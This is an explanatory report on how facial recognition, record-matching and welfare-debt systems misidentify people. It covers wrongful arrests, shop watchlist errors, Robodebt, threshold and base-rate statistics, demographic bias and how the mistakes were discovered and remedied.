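# How misidentification by automated systems is discovered, contested and remedied

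## What counts as misidentification by an automated system?

An automated system misidentifies a person when its output leads someone to treat that person as something they are not, such as a suspect, a thief, a debtor or a fraudster. Police forces, shops and welfare agencies use software that compares faces or records in bulk and flags individuals to staff, including some who have done nothing wrong.

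In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps of Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota, after facial recognition software had produced her photograph as a lead. She spent about six months in custody before bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time and prosecutors dropped the charges, according to the legal complaint described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

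Early in 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London made Warren Rajah leave after confusing him with someone the facial recognition system listed as an offender. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury's slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*.

The Australian government claimed A$2,754 from Deanna Amato, a former welfare recipient, after a computer compared tax data with the income she had reported. A recalculation showed that she had been overpaid A$1.48, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*.

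A wrong result from an automated system is a false positive. It becomes a misidentification when an officer, a shop guard or a debt office acts on it as if it were true. For example, a police face search can return hundreds of strangers' photographs, but if an analyst discards one, the person in it has not been misidentified.

### Record, match, inference and action errors

A record error is a false entry in the database. Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated* mentions a woman at a Home Bargains store in Greater Manchester whom staff had wrongly put on the shop's watchlist, the database of people its cameras look for. Facewatch, which supplies the system, confirmed the mistake. When a camera picks out someone like her, it has matched her face correctly, but the accusation is still false. More accurate face matching would not have helped her and,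 if anything, would flag her more reliably.

A match error links a person to a record or image that belongs to someone else. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, describe how this happened to Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma. Somebody impersonated account holders at Maryland bank branches and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a camera image of the culprit to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and a member of the list ran it through facial recognition and sent back Williams's name. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

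In an inference error, the system has the right person but draws a false conclusion about them. Amato's debt came from Robodebt, a scheme that averaged a person's tax-office income over a period and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Someone who worked for half the period and claimed benefits in the other half would appear to have been earning throughout.

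Most welfare cases are inference errors in which the agency knew exactly whom it was billing, so it is debatable whether they count as misidentification. This report includes them because the people affected face much the same work as someone arrested on a false face match. Someone with a false debt must find out that the claim exists, show that it is wrong and get the money back. Robodebt also put the burden of proof on the recipient. Beach records that anyone who failed to explain the discrepancy was found to owe the money, and SBS reported that the explanation could require payslips going back to 2010.

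An action error happens after the system produces its output, when staff or officers act against the wrong person. Sainsbury's told Asian Trader that the system had correctly detected an offender entering the store and that staff then approached Rajah instead. Facewatch said that he had never been on its database. An alert had sent staff looking for someone to remove, so even on the companies' account, their conclusion that the technology was not at fault is true only in a narrow sense. Sainsbury's cites an accuracy rate of 99.98 per cent for the system. If that rate counts matches, it presumably leaves Rajah out, because the software never matched him to anything.

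The categories can overlap. In the Maryland case, the bank's investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified Williams. Police in two other counties heard only that the culprit had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the earlier investigation. For them the match error had become something like a record error, because they were given the name of a suspect in an open case, with no sign that a face search had produced it.

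### How a face search works

The probe image is the picture of the unknown person. Software finds the face in it and converts the face into a template, a string of numbers designed to be similar for photographs of the same person. The database already holds a template for each of its photographs. In a one-to-many search, the software compares the probe's template with all of them, scores each one for similarity and ranks them by score. The candidate list is the top of that ranking.

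Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft that a shop camera had recorded. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the facial recognition search from documents in his lawsuit. The probe image came from video stills that the police's own assessment rated as poor. The database held about 49 million images, including current and expired Michigan driving licence photographs. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams ranked ninth on one list, while his current licence photograph, also in the database, appeared on neither. An analyst reviewed the candidates, noted several features that seemed consistent with the probe, and chose him.

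There was one thief, so nearly everybody on those two lists was innocent, whatever the analyst did. The software also fills a fixed-length list whether or not the culprit is in the database. Because it ranks individual pictures, photographs of the same person can receive very different ranks, as Williams's two did.

Police call the chosen candidate an investigative lead. They often then hold a photo lineup, in which a witness sees the candidate's picture among pictures of people known to be innocent, as *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes.

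A threshold is a minimum score, and the software reports nothing below it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) measured how a threshold affects search results in a system intended for British police. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not.

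| Threshold | Person in database: search found them | Person not in database: search returned somebody anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,010 | 100% | 5% |
| 2,343 | 100% | 1% |
| 3,500 | 100% | 0% |
| 7,727 | 95% | 0% |
| 8,640 | 90% | 0% |

True matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, and the best wrong candidates scored between 1,077 and 3,051. Any threshold between the two ranges therefore gave perfect results on these photographs, which were generally of good quality. The National Physical Laboratory cautions that the ranges can shift with image quality, so a threshold chosen for sharp portraits may not work for frames from a shop camera.

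These scores can be interpreted only by comparing them with other scores from the same software. They are not probabilities, so a score of 3,500 does not correspond to any particular likelihood that two pictures show the same person. In slides by Patrick Grother, who tests face recognition algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best candidate in an example search scores only 3.142.

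The same slides describe two ways to use one ranked list. An investigator can review the top eight candidates regardless of score, or the operator can set a threshold of 3.0 so that the system reports only candidates that score above it. In the example, the threshold leaves one candidate and excludes the runner-up, which scored 2.998. Grother calls the second method "lights out" because no person reviews the result.

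### Live cameras and watchlists

The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) lists three ways British police use the technology: retrospective, live and operator-initiated. In a retrospective search, officers have a picture from an incident and try to identify the person in it. In an operator-initiated search, an officer photographs someone with a mobile device and searches the database on the spot.

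In live facial recognition, the police or a shop already have a list of people they want to find, and every face that passes the camera becomes a probe to be checked against it. London's Metropolitan Police recorded 962 arrests from live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the government's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. That figure does not measure how often the cameras flagged the wrong person.

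The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described match errors in shops in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. Employees uploaded pictures of people the company accused of actual or attempted crimes, often screenshots from security video or phone photos. When the software matched a customer to a picture, it sent an alert to employees' work phones. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. According to the FTC, one picture generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, within five days. Nearly all of those alerts must have been match errors, because one person could not have visited so many distant stores in that time.

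Retrospective searches and live cameras put different people at risk of misidentification. A false positive in a retrospective search affects someone in the database, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, and in Michigan that could be almost anyone who had ever held a driving licence. With a live camera, it affects someone who walks past. Live alerts also leave less time for checking. Detectives with a candidate list can spend weeks checking alibis before they act, though they may not, while a shop assistant with an alert has only until the customer leaves.

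### Linking records by name and date of birth

Welfare agencies, tax offices and police forces also match people without pictures, by joining records from separate databases. If both databases hold the same reliable identity number, the join is simple. Otherwise, the software compares names, dates of birth and perhaps addresses, and treats two records as belonging to one person when enough details agree.

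The trade-off resembles the one with face thresholds. A strict rule misses the woman who is Catherine in one file and Katherine in the other, and loosening it merges the records of strangers. Even an exact match on name and date of birth can join two different people. Suppose 1,000 people on a national register share a full name, and their births are spread evenly over sixty years, or about 21,900 days. They form 499,500 possible pairs, and roughly one pair in 21,900 will share a birth date by chance, so the register would contain about 23 pairs of people with the same name and date of birth. The real number would be higher, because first names go in and out of fashion and births therefore cluster.

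A match error is a false link between records that puts one person's wages, debts or convictions in another person's file. A correct link can still produce a wrong result. Robodebt compared Amato's own tax data with her own welfare record, but the debt it raised against her was almost entirely fictitious.

### Discovery, contest and remedy

Putting an error right involves three steps, which are often taken by different people and can be years apart. Discovery means somebody learns of the error. Contesting a decision means challenging it as wrong and asking for it to be changed. A remedy puts the error right through release, correction, deletion, repayment, compensation, an apology or a changed practice.

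Misidentification can be hard to discover because a person may not know about the accusation, or may know about it without knowing that software produced it. Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, sent eight letters to Amato's former address, and she learned of the debt when the government took her A$1,700 tax refund. Kimberlee Williams learned of the Maryland warrants during a routine identity check at the gate of a military base, and heard about the face search only later. According to the FTC, Rite Aid told its employees not to reveal to customers that it used facial recognition.

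Succeeding at one step does not guarantee the next. Prosecutors dropped the last charges against Williams, and the jail released her onto the street in December, halfway across the country from home, with no phone and no money. She had also lost her job. A remedy can also come before anyone rules on the challenge. SBS reported that the Australian government cancelled a A$4,000 debt against Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, while her case was still before the courts, which left undecided whether the method behind it was lawful. Amato's case, by contrast, produced a ruling and A$92 in interest.

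What counts as a correction depends on the kind of error. A record error is corrected by deleting the record, including any copies sent to other organisations. A match error is corrected by unlinking the person from the record. The record itself may be accurate, in which case it should stay, attached to the right person or to nobody. An inference error is corrected by recalculating from better data. Deleting Amato's file would not have corrected the error in her case, because the file was hers but the calculation was wrong.

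An action error leaves nothing in the database to fix. Rajah sent Facewatch his photograph and a copy of his passport and learned that it held no incidents or alerts about him. That was correct, but it did nothing to stop staff from repeating the mistake. The people who act on alerts have to change what they do, and Sainsbury's responded with extra training. Later in 2026 its staff removed another innocent shopper. Facewatch again blamed human error, and this time the supermarket paused the cameras, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*.

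## Why do accurate systems still pick out innocent people?

A face search compares the probe image with every photograph in the database, so there are many chances for a wrong match even if each comparison is very unlikely to be wrong. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many people on the watchlist turn up, which the software doesn't affect.

### Errors add up across a large database

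Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10 million comparisons. Call this false match rate f, and let N be the number of people in the database. If the person in the probe image is not among them, the chance that the search produces at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

The chance that a search produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the chance of a false match in a single comparison and N is the number of entries in the database. If f is 1 in 10 million, that chance is about 1% with 100,000 entries, about 63% with 10 million, and over 99% with 49 million, the size of the Michigan database.

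The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the formula in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. When the result is small, N × f is a good approximation.

The formula holds only if the comparisons are independent, and in practice they are not. A blurred probe may resemble many stored faces at once, and the database may hold several photographs of the same look-alike. The average number of false matches per search is still N × f, but they are concentrated in fewer searches, so the real chance of at least one false match tends to be lower than 63%. NIST adds that a significant minority of algorithms do not follow the formula at all, and that some of these adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate the same as the database grows.

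For a live camera, N is the length of the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used street video in which volunteers had walked past police cameras among the public. At a threshold used in some police deployments, the false alert rate was about 1 in 5,700 passes with 18,000 faces on the watchlist and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. The laboratory tested with 180,000 faces and scaled the results down in proportion, so both rates depend on the approximation above. They imply roughly one false match in 100 million comparisons, a tenth of the rate in the worked example.

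### Searching for someone who is not in the database

A search that returns a fixed number of candidates fills its list even when the culprit isn't in the database, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in those cases at 100%. A better algorithm doesn't lower that rate, because somebody still ranks first. In a larger database, the top-ranked person will also tend to look more like the culprit, because there are more faces to choose from.

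According to Grother, a search will always succeed if the operator has a recent leading algorithm and an unmanipulated image of adequate quality, the stored photograph is not too old, and the person is in the database. A detective with a picture of an unknown thief usually cannot check whether the thief is in the database.

If a search returns no candidates, the operator can lower the threshold. Grother sketches a search with Clearview AI's software in which a threshold of 45 produces no candidates and an optional second attempt at 42 produces two leads.

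### How many listed people walk in

If a chain of shops scans a million faces and one scan in every 50,000 produces a false alert, staff will receive 20 false alerts. If the cameras also correctly pick out 90 people on the watchlist, staff will receive 110 alerts in total, and 82% of them will be right. If the cameras correctly pick out only nine, staff will receive 29 alerts, and 31% will be right. The software is equally good in both cases, but in the second, a shop assistant who trusts every alert will accuse the wrong person more than two times in three.

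The results from London's Metropolitan Police are close to the favourable end of the range. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true, and the false positive rate was three per million faces. A supermarket trial in New Zealand had a similar rate of doubtful alerts per scan, but a much larger share of its alerts were doubtful.

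### The New Zealand supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island ran live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024, while New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner held an inquiry. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the system scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat scans of the same person, and raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches.

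| | Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | Foodstuffs trial, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,077 | 1,742 |
| True or confirmed | 2,067 (99.5%) | 1,208 (69%) |
| False or unconfirmed, per million scans | 3 | 2.4 |
| True or confirmed, per million scans | about 600 | 5 |

The comparison is rough because an unconfirmed alert may have been correct, and repeat scans make the supermarkets' rates lower than they would be per visitor. Still, correct alerts made up a far smaller share of the supermarkets' scans, which alone would make each alert less likely to be correct.

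Two trained employees had to verify a match before anyone acted on it. Staff still approached nine people who were not the person on the watchlist, and asked two of them to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). The inquiry attributed all nine cases to human error.

The true number may be higher. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, Sagen cites the full inquiry report's estimate of up to 13 failures of the checking procedure. In another 104 cases the stores' notes were incomplete. In 31 of those, staff had definitely approached somebody, but nobody had recorded whether the match was right. Sagen adds the 13 and the 104 to get 117 potential failures. That total is an upper limit, because a missing note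 doesn't show that staff stopped the wrong person, but the gaps in the records mean that nine is a minimum. Sagen also quotes the trial's evaluator, who judged that facial recognition had most likely increased false approaches, because staff were approaching more people overall.

In June 2025 Webster concluded that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He considered it highly intrusive to collect every visitor's face, but found that safeguards, such as deleting almost all the images within a minute, had reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. He also found the system effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. His office was less sure about bias, because overseas developers had built the software without training it on New Zealand's population, and it might work less well for Māori and Pacific people. Webster therefore wanted human checks on every alert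 and monitoring of how skin tone affected accuracy.

The stores have kept using the system. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) cites the evaluator's estimate that the system had prevented about 369 serious incidents by July 2026.

### A 93% score is not a 93% chance

During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the score that triggered an alert from 90% to 92.5%. The Commissioner's office described this score as the "likelihood of the images matching", in a statement in New Zealand Security Magazine's *Supermarket trial of FRT* (2025). If the score were a likelihood, at least nine in ten alerts should have been right, but staff confirmed only 69%. Foodstuffs has since raised the threshold to 93%, which it calls an "accuracy level".

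A similarity score measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that a match is right, even when a company writes it as a percentage. That probability also depends on whether the right person is in the database and how many other people are in it, and the score reflects neither.

A high match score is not the probability that the system has found the right person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports searches for people who were not in the database, using Cognitec software that scores faces from 0 to 1. About a third of those searches returned somebody who scored above 0.7, though every one of those candidates was wrong. Similarly, the 93% score that preceded Robert Dillon's wrongful arrest in Florida did not mean that he was 93% likely to be the man in the picture.

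### What 99.98% accuracy could mean

Facewatch also claims the 99.98% accuracy that Sainsbury's cited, and it has reported 50,288 alerts in a single month. If 99.98% is the share of alerts that are correct, about ten alerts that month were wrong, or around 120 a year at the same pace. But the figure could also be one of these:

- **The share of all scanned faces that the system handles correctly.** Most customers are not on the watchlist, and the system is right every time it ignores one of them. By this measure the New Zealand trial was at least 99.9998% accurate, even though staff could not confirm 31% of its alerts. A system with 99.98% accuracy could make 200 errors in a million scans.
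- **The share of comparisons between two different people that come out right.** This would be a poor result. It means one false match in 5,000 comparisons, so a watchlist of 1,000 faces would wrongly flag about 18% of the people who walked in.
- **The share of listed people whom the system recognises.** This measures missed offenders and gives no information about innocent customers.
- **The share of alerts that survive a human check, or that nobody disputes.** A customer who leaves quietly after a false accusation would then count as a success.

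No version of the accuracy rate accounts for mistakes in the watchlist itself. Shops supply entries for Facewatch's watchlist, and if they wrongly list a customer, as happened to the woman at Home Bargains, each alert about that customer would count as a correct match and raise the accuracy rate.

### Differences by race, sex and age

A system normally applies the same score threshold to everyone. If it tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, the first group will get more false matches.

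NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports on searches of 858,098 visa-style photographs against 727,975 photographs from border crossings. With one algorithm, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women. NIST cautions that the make-up of the database affects these results. It contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances of a false match. If most false matches are between women from the same region, this explains a factor of only about 3.4, and the remaining gap of about 60 times comes from the first algorithm.

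British police use the Cognitec software to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec and its planned replacement, the Idemia algorithm, on the same photographs of 401 volunteers. The table shows how often each returned a false match when the person sought was not among the photographs searched, at thresholds where their overall rates were similar.

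| Person searched for | Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| All women | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| All men | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Over 41 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The Idemia differences in the table were not statistically significant, and they disappeared at the thresholds that gave perfect results. With only 401 volunteers, however, the test could have missed moderate differences. At a threshold of 0.9, Cognitec's software produced no false positives, but it missed 8% of all the people who were in the database and 13% of the Black people who were in it.

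A false match is usually someone from the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. Who gets misidentified therefore also depends on whom the police search for, and the laboratory found that this can matter more than bias in the algorithm. With equal numbers of probes from each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top wrong candidates. When the laboratory weighted the probes to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9%.

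Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. On the laboratory's good photographs, even the strictest threshold lost only 8% of true matches. The much larger fall in real searches suggests either that many of the lost leads were false or that police pictures score far lower than the laboratory's. The published figures don't show which.

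The Home Office has not disclosed the current threshold, but it says the hit rate at that threshold is over 99%. In the laboratory's test, Cognitec reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the large group differences appear. Wilding and Boffey write that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. It is not known how many people officers questioned after a wrong match.

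Live cameras have the same problem. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test, only three volunteers triggered false alerts at a threshold of 55, even with 180,000 faces on the watchlist. They were an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man, but three people are too few for a meaningful comparison between groups. At a threshold of 50, the differences in false alerts by ethnicity and gender were significant. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the worst-affected group had a false alert rate above 1 in 1,000, the limit that police guidance suggests for most deployments.

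### Poor images and close relatives

The volunteers' photographs in the two database tests had about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police search with images from security cameras, phones, dashcams and doorbells. Grother shows that a poor image can falsely match the wrong person. When he compared a face image of 32 by 24 pixels with a picture of a different person, the software gave a high score. Turning the head away from the camera also raises the rates of both false matches and misses.

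A search that misses the culprit's own photograph can also put innocent people at risk, because everyone left on the candidate list is innocent. Ageing is one cause of such misses. In a test Grother presents, searches missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photographs were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

Accurate systems can confuse identical twins even with good images. The volunteers included one pair, whose scores against each other fell within the range typical of true matches. The National Physical Laboratory left those comparisons out of its false positive figures, so an innocent twin could still be misidentified at the thresholds that gave perfect results. Grother puts identical twins at 0.7% of the US population.

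### Are current algorithms good enough?

Much of the concern about bias goes back to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a NIST study of 189 algorithms. It found that African American women were more likely than other groups to receive a false positive in one-to-many searches, according to ID Tech Wire's summary. Supporters of the technology reply that current algorithms make far fewer errors, and the evidence for that is strong.

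IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it came first in most scenarios in NIST's one-to-many results from August 2026, including searches of a database of 12 million people, and that it made more than 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. Grother added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. Searches using later photographs of him, including one in full profile, returned the portrait in first place with a high score.

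These gains reach the public only when operators install the new software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the Police National Database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec told the outlet that later upgrades had made matching more accurate and significantly reduced bias. Grother also names the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and recommends replacing them regularly.

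A new algorithm also needs a suitable threshold, and larger databases can cancel out the improvement. If a new algorithm makes a tenth as many false matches per comparison but the police search a database of ten times as many people, the chance of a false match stays about the same.

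## How does a false face match lead to an arrest, and how does the mistake come to light?

To arrest someone in the United States, police generally need probable cause, or enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the person committed the crime. Many police policies treat a face match as a lead that falls short of that standard. In the known wrongful arrests, officers usually tried to meet the standard by looking at the pictures again themselves or having a witness look at them.

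### From a phone photo to a warrant

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Nine months later, police arrested Robert Dillon for it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing on his behalf, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his account of the events leading to the arrest.

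An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face in the photographs was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The complaint alleges that these photographs were used for the face search, although police could have exported the video itself. The restaurant's manager told police that the suspect was a regular, so older footage might have shown him more clearly. The suspect also seemed to have ordered online or through an app, which would have left a record of who paid. According to the complaint, police didn't ask for the older footage or the payment record.

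They sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search. He reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features". The ACLU alleges that he didn't say how many other candidates the search had returned, how they had scored, or that the result was only a lead.

The investigating officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon, a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, said he had never been there and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer could have checked the footage for the scar. By Dillon's account, the officer replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man in the footage. Dillon then called his local police and the Jacksonville Beach police, and both told him the call sounded like a hoax. He heard nothing more for eight months.

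In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, including one of Dillon, and she wrote that she was 100 per cent sure he was the man. Police had some reason to ask her because she knew the regular customer by sight, though she had been busy that night and had not heard everything he said to the girl. Nobody showed the girl the photographs.

Two days later, a search of licence-plate readers found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. This should have made the officer doubt the match, because the suspect was a regular customer and Dillon lived 300 miles away. It didn't prove Dillon was elsewhere, since he could have travelled in another car or avoided the cameras.

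On 31 July, after six months with no entries in the file, the officer applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application included the 93% figure and the manager's identification. According to the ACLU, it left out everything in Dillon's favour: the plate search, his denial, his scar, the distance, the suspect's regular visits and the poor quality of the pictures.

A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in jail, then paid $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later.

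### Why a photo lineup does not confirm a face match

A lineup is useful when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to his face, such as a fingerprint or a bank transfer. If he is innocent, he probably doesn't look much like the culprit, so a witness has no particular reason to pick him. A face search removes this protection because it selects people who look like the culprit. The other pictures in the lineup, known as fillers, can increase the risk of a mistaken pick, because police choose them to resemble the suspect and they will often look less like the culprit than he does.

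Suppose a witness would pick out the real culprit 60% of the time, and an innocent suspect found through other evidence 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If the innocent suspect is a close look-alike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, a pick is only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is guilty. The pick then adds almost nothing to the face match, though it looks like a second piece of evidence on a warrant application.

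Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, makes the same point in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). He says the software may have found someone so similar to the culprit that many people couldn't tell the two apart, and "of course they're going to pick him."

Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups built around a face match. In a complaint filed three months later, the ACLU attributes more than half of the 15 cases then known to such lineups.

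Officers can also steer a witness towards the match. In St. Louis, detectives investigating an assault on a security guard searched a mugshot database with a blurry picture of a man in a hood and surgical mask. They then showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and had repeatedly told them he remembered almost nothing. The Washington Post describes body-camera footage in which the guard discards the picture of Christopher Gatlin, the man from the face search, and points to somebody else. A detective told him to picture the men in a stocking cap, and he changed his mind and chose Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence when police filed their complaint against Gatlin. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

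Witnesses made such mistakes long before police had face recognition. The same investigation cites 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken identification, more than a quarter of the US total.

If there is no lineup, an officer may compare the candidate's picture with the probe image. This comparison has the same weakness, because the software returned that picture because it resembled the probe. Police in Maryland relied on such comparisons in the case of Kimberlee Williams.

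### One match passed between three counties

None of the three Maryland police forces that sought Williams had run the face search. Her name had reached the bank's investigator through a mailing list called Crimedex. According to letters that the ACLU (2026) sent to the forces, the investigator wrote a memo to police in March 2020 but didn't explain who had run the search, which image they had used, how many other candidates there were or who had compared the faces.

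In April 2020, 14 months before Williams's arrest, a Montgomery County detective wrote in an email that it was unclear how the bank had identified her and that police would need "a separate verification", copying in police from elsewhere who were working on the frauds. Yet none of the three forces seems to have looked for independent evidence, according to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*.

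Montgomery County's warrant application stated that Williams had been "identified" and that the detective had confirmed this by comparing a photograph of the suspect with an older photograph of Williams. It didn't mention that the identification came from a face search run by an unknown person, according to the ACLU of Maryland. A judge who knew that could have asked what else connected Williams, who was in Oklahoma, to Maryland banks.

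Police had plenty of evidence to check. Williams had posted on social media from Oklahoma around the time of the thefts, and the posts included their locations. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected to the accounts, but Yu and Wessler point out that police didn't investigate that name.

Williams spent 23 days in an Oklahoma jail and more than three months in Montgomery County's jail. Montgomery County prosecutors dropped their charges in October 2021, but the other two counties, which had relied on the same match, were still pursuing theirs. Officers moved her to a jail in Prince George's County, where she spent another two months before the last cases ended.

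### The face on a fake ID

A photo on a fake identity card led police to Angela Lipps. According to ABC News's account of her complaint, a woman had used the card while committing thefts at several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo through a face search, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media.

The photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it, so even a correct match to that photograph could have led police to an innocent woman. Security cameras had also recorded the suspect. Lipps says that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from the suspect's. If so, a careful comparison with the footage could have cleared her.

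A Fargo detective requested a warrant for Lipps's arrest, although she had never been to North Dakota. US Marshals arrested her while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She then spent several months in a Tennessee jail while the authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so the false match may not account for all of her six months in custody. In North Dakota she could not pay the $100,000 bond and stayed in jail until Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer had produced her bank records. Police could have sought those records before arresting her. By the time she got out, she had lost her home and car.

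The Fargo police at first denied doing anything wrong. In March 2026 their chief admitted that the investigation contained errors, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026).

A mistake before the search also led to the arrest of Jason Vernau in Miami in July 2024. A bank investigator looking into a fraudulent $36,000 cheque sent footage of the wrong customer to police. The software correctly identified that customer as Vernau, who had cashed a legitimate cheque for $1,500 at the same branch on the same day. He spent three days in jail. Police could have found the mistake by comparing the time on the footage with the time of the fraud, or by looking at Vernau's account.

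### Arrests without other evidence

For *Arrested by AI*, The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 lacked the detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23 departments had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

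The departments that kept good records and agreed to release them may not be typical, so two-thirds is not an estimate for American police as a whole. An arrest without other evidence can still be of the right person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested four people this way, and one of them pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense when identifying suspects.

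In several of the known wrongful arrests, police already had evidence against the match or could have got it by looking at the suspect. The details below come from Yu and Wessler, The Washington Post and the ACLU's complaint.

| Person arrested | Where police sought them, and when they were arrested | What contradicted the match |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, February 2019 | DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else |
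| Michael Oliver | Detroit, July 2019 | He had tattoos covering both arms |
| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, November 2022 | He had a mole on his face that the culprit did not have |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams | New York City, April 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

### Who finds the mistake

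The accused person or a lawyer usually finds the evidence that ends the case, often after the arrest. Reid's lawyer pointed out the mole. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office wanted Jalil Richardson of North Carolina over a stolen car, but his time sheets showed that he was at work in his home state when it was stolen, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. He spent about a month in a Charlotte jail and another 50 days in jail in Jacksonville, the Atlanta Black Star reports. He told Action News Jax that investigators had never checked whether he was even in Florida (*Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, 2026).

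In 2022 Maryland police arrested Alonzo Sawyer for an assault on a bus driver after pressing a probation officer to confirm that he was the attacker. Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront the probation officer, who withdrew the identification and apologised.

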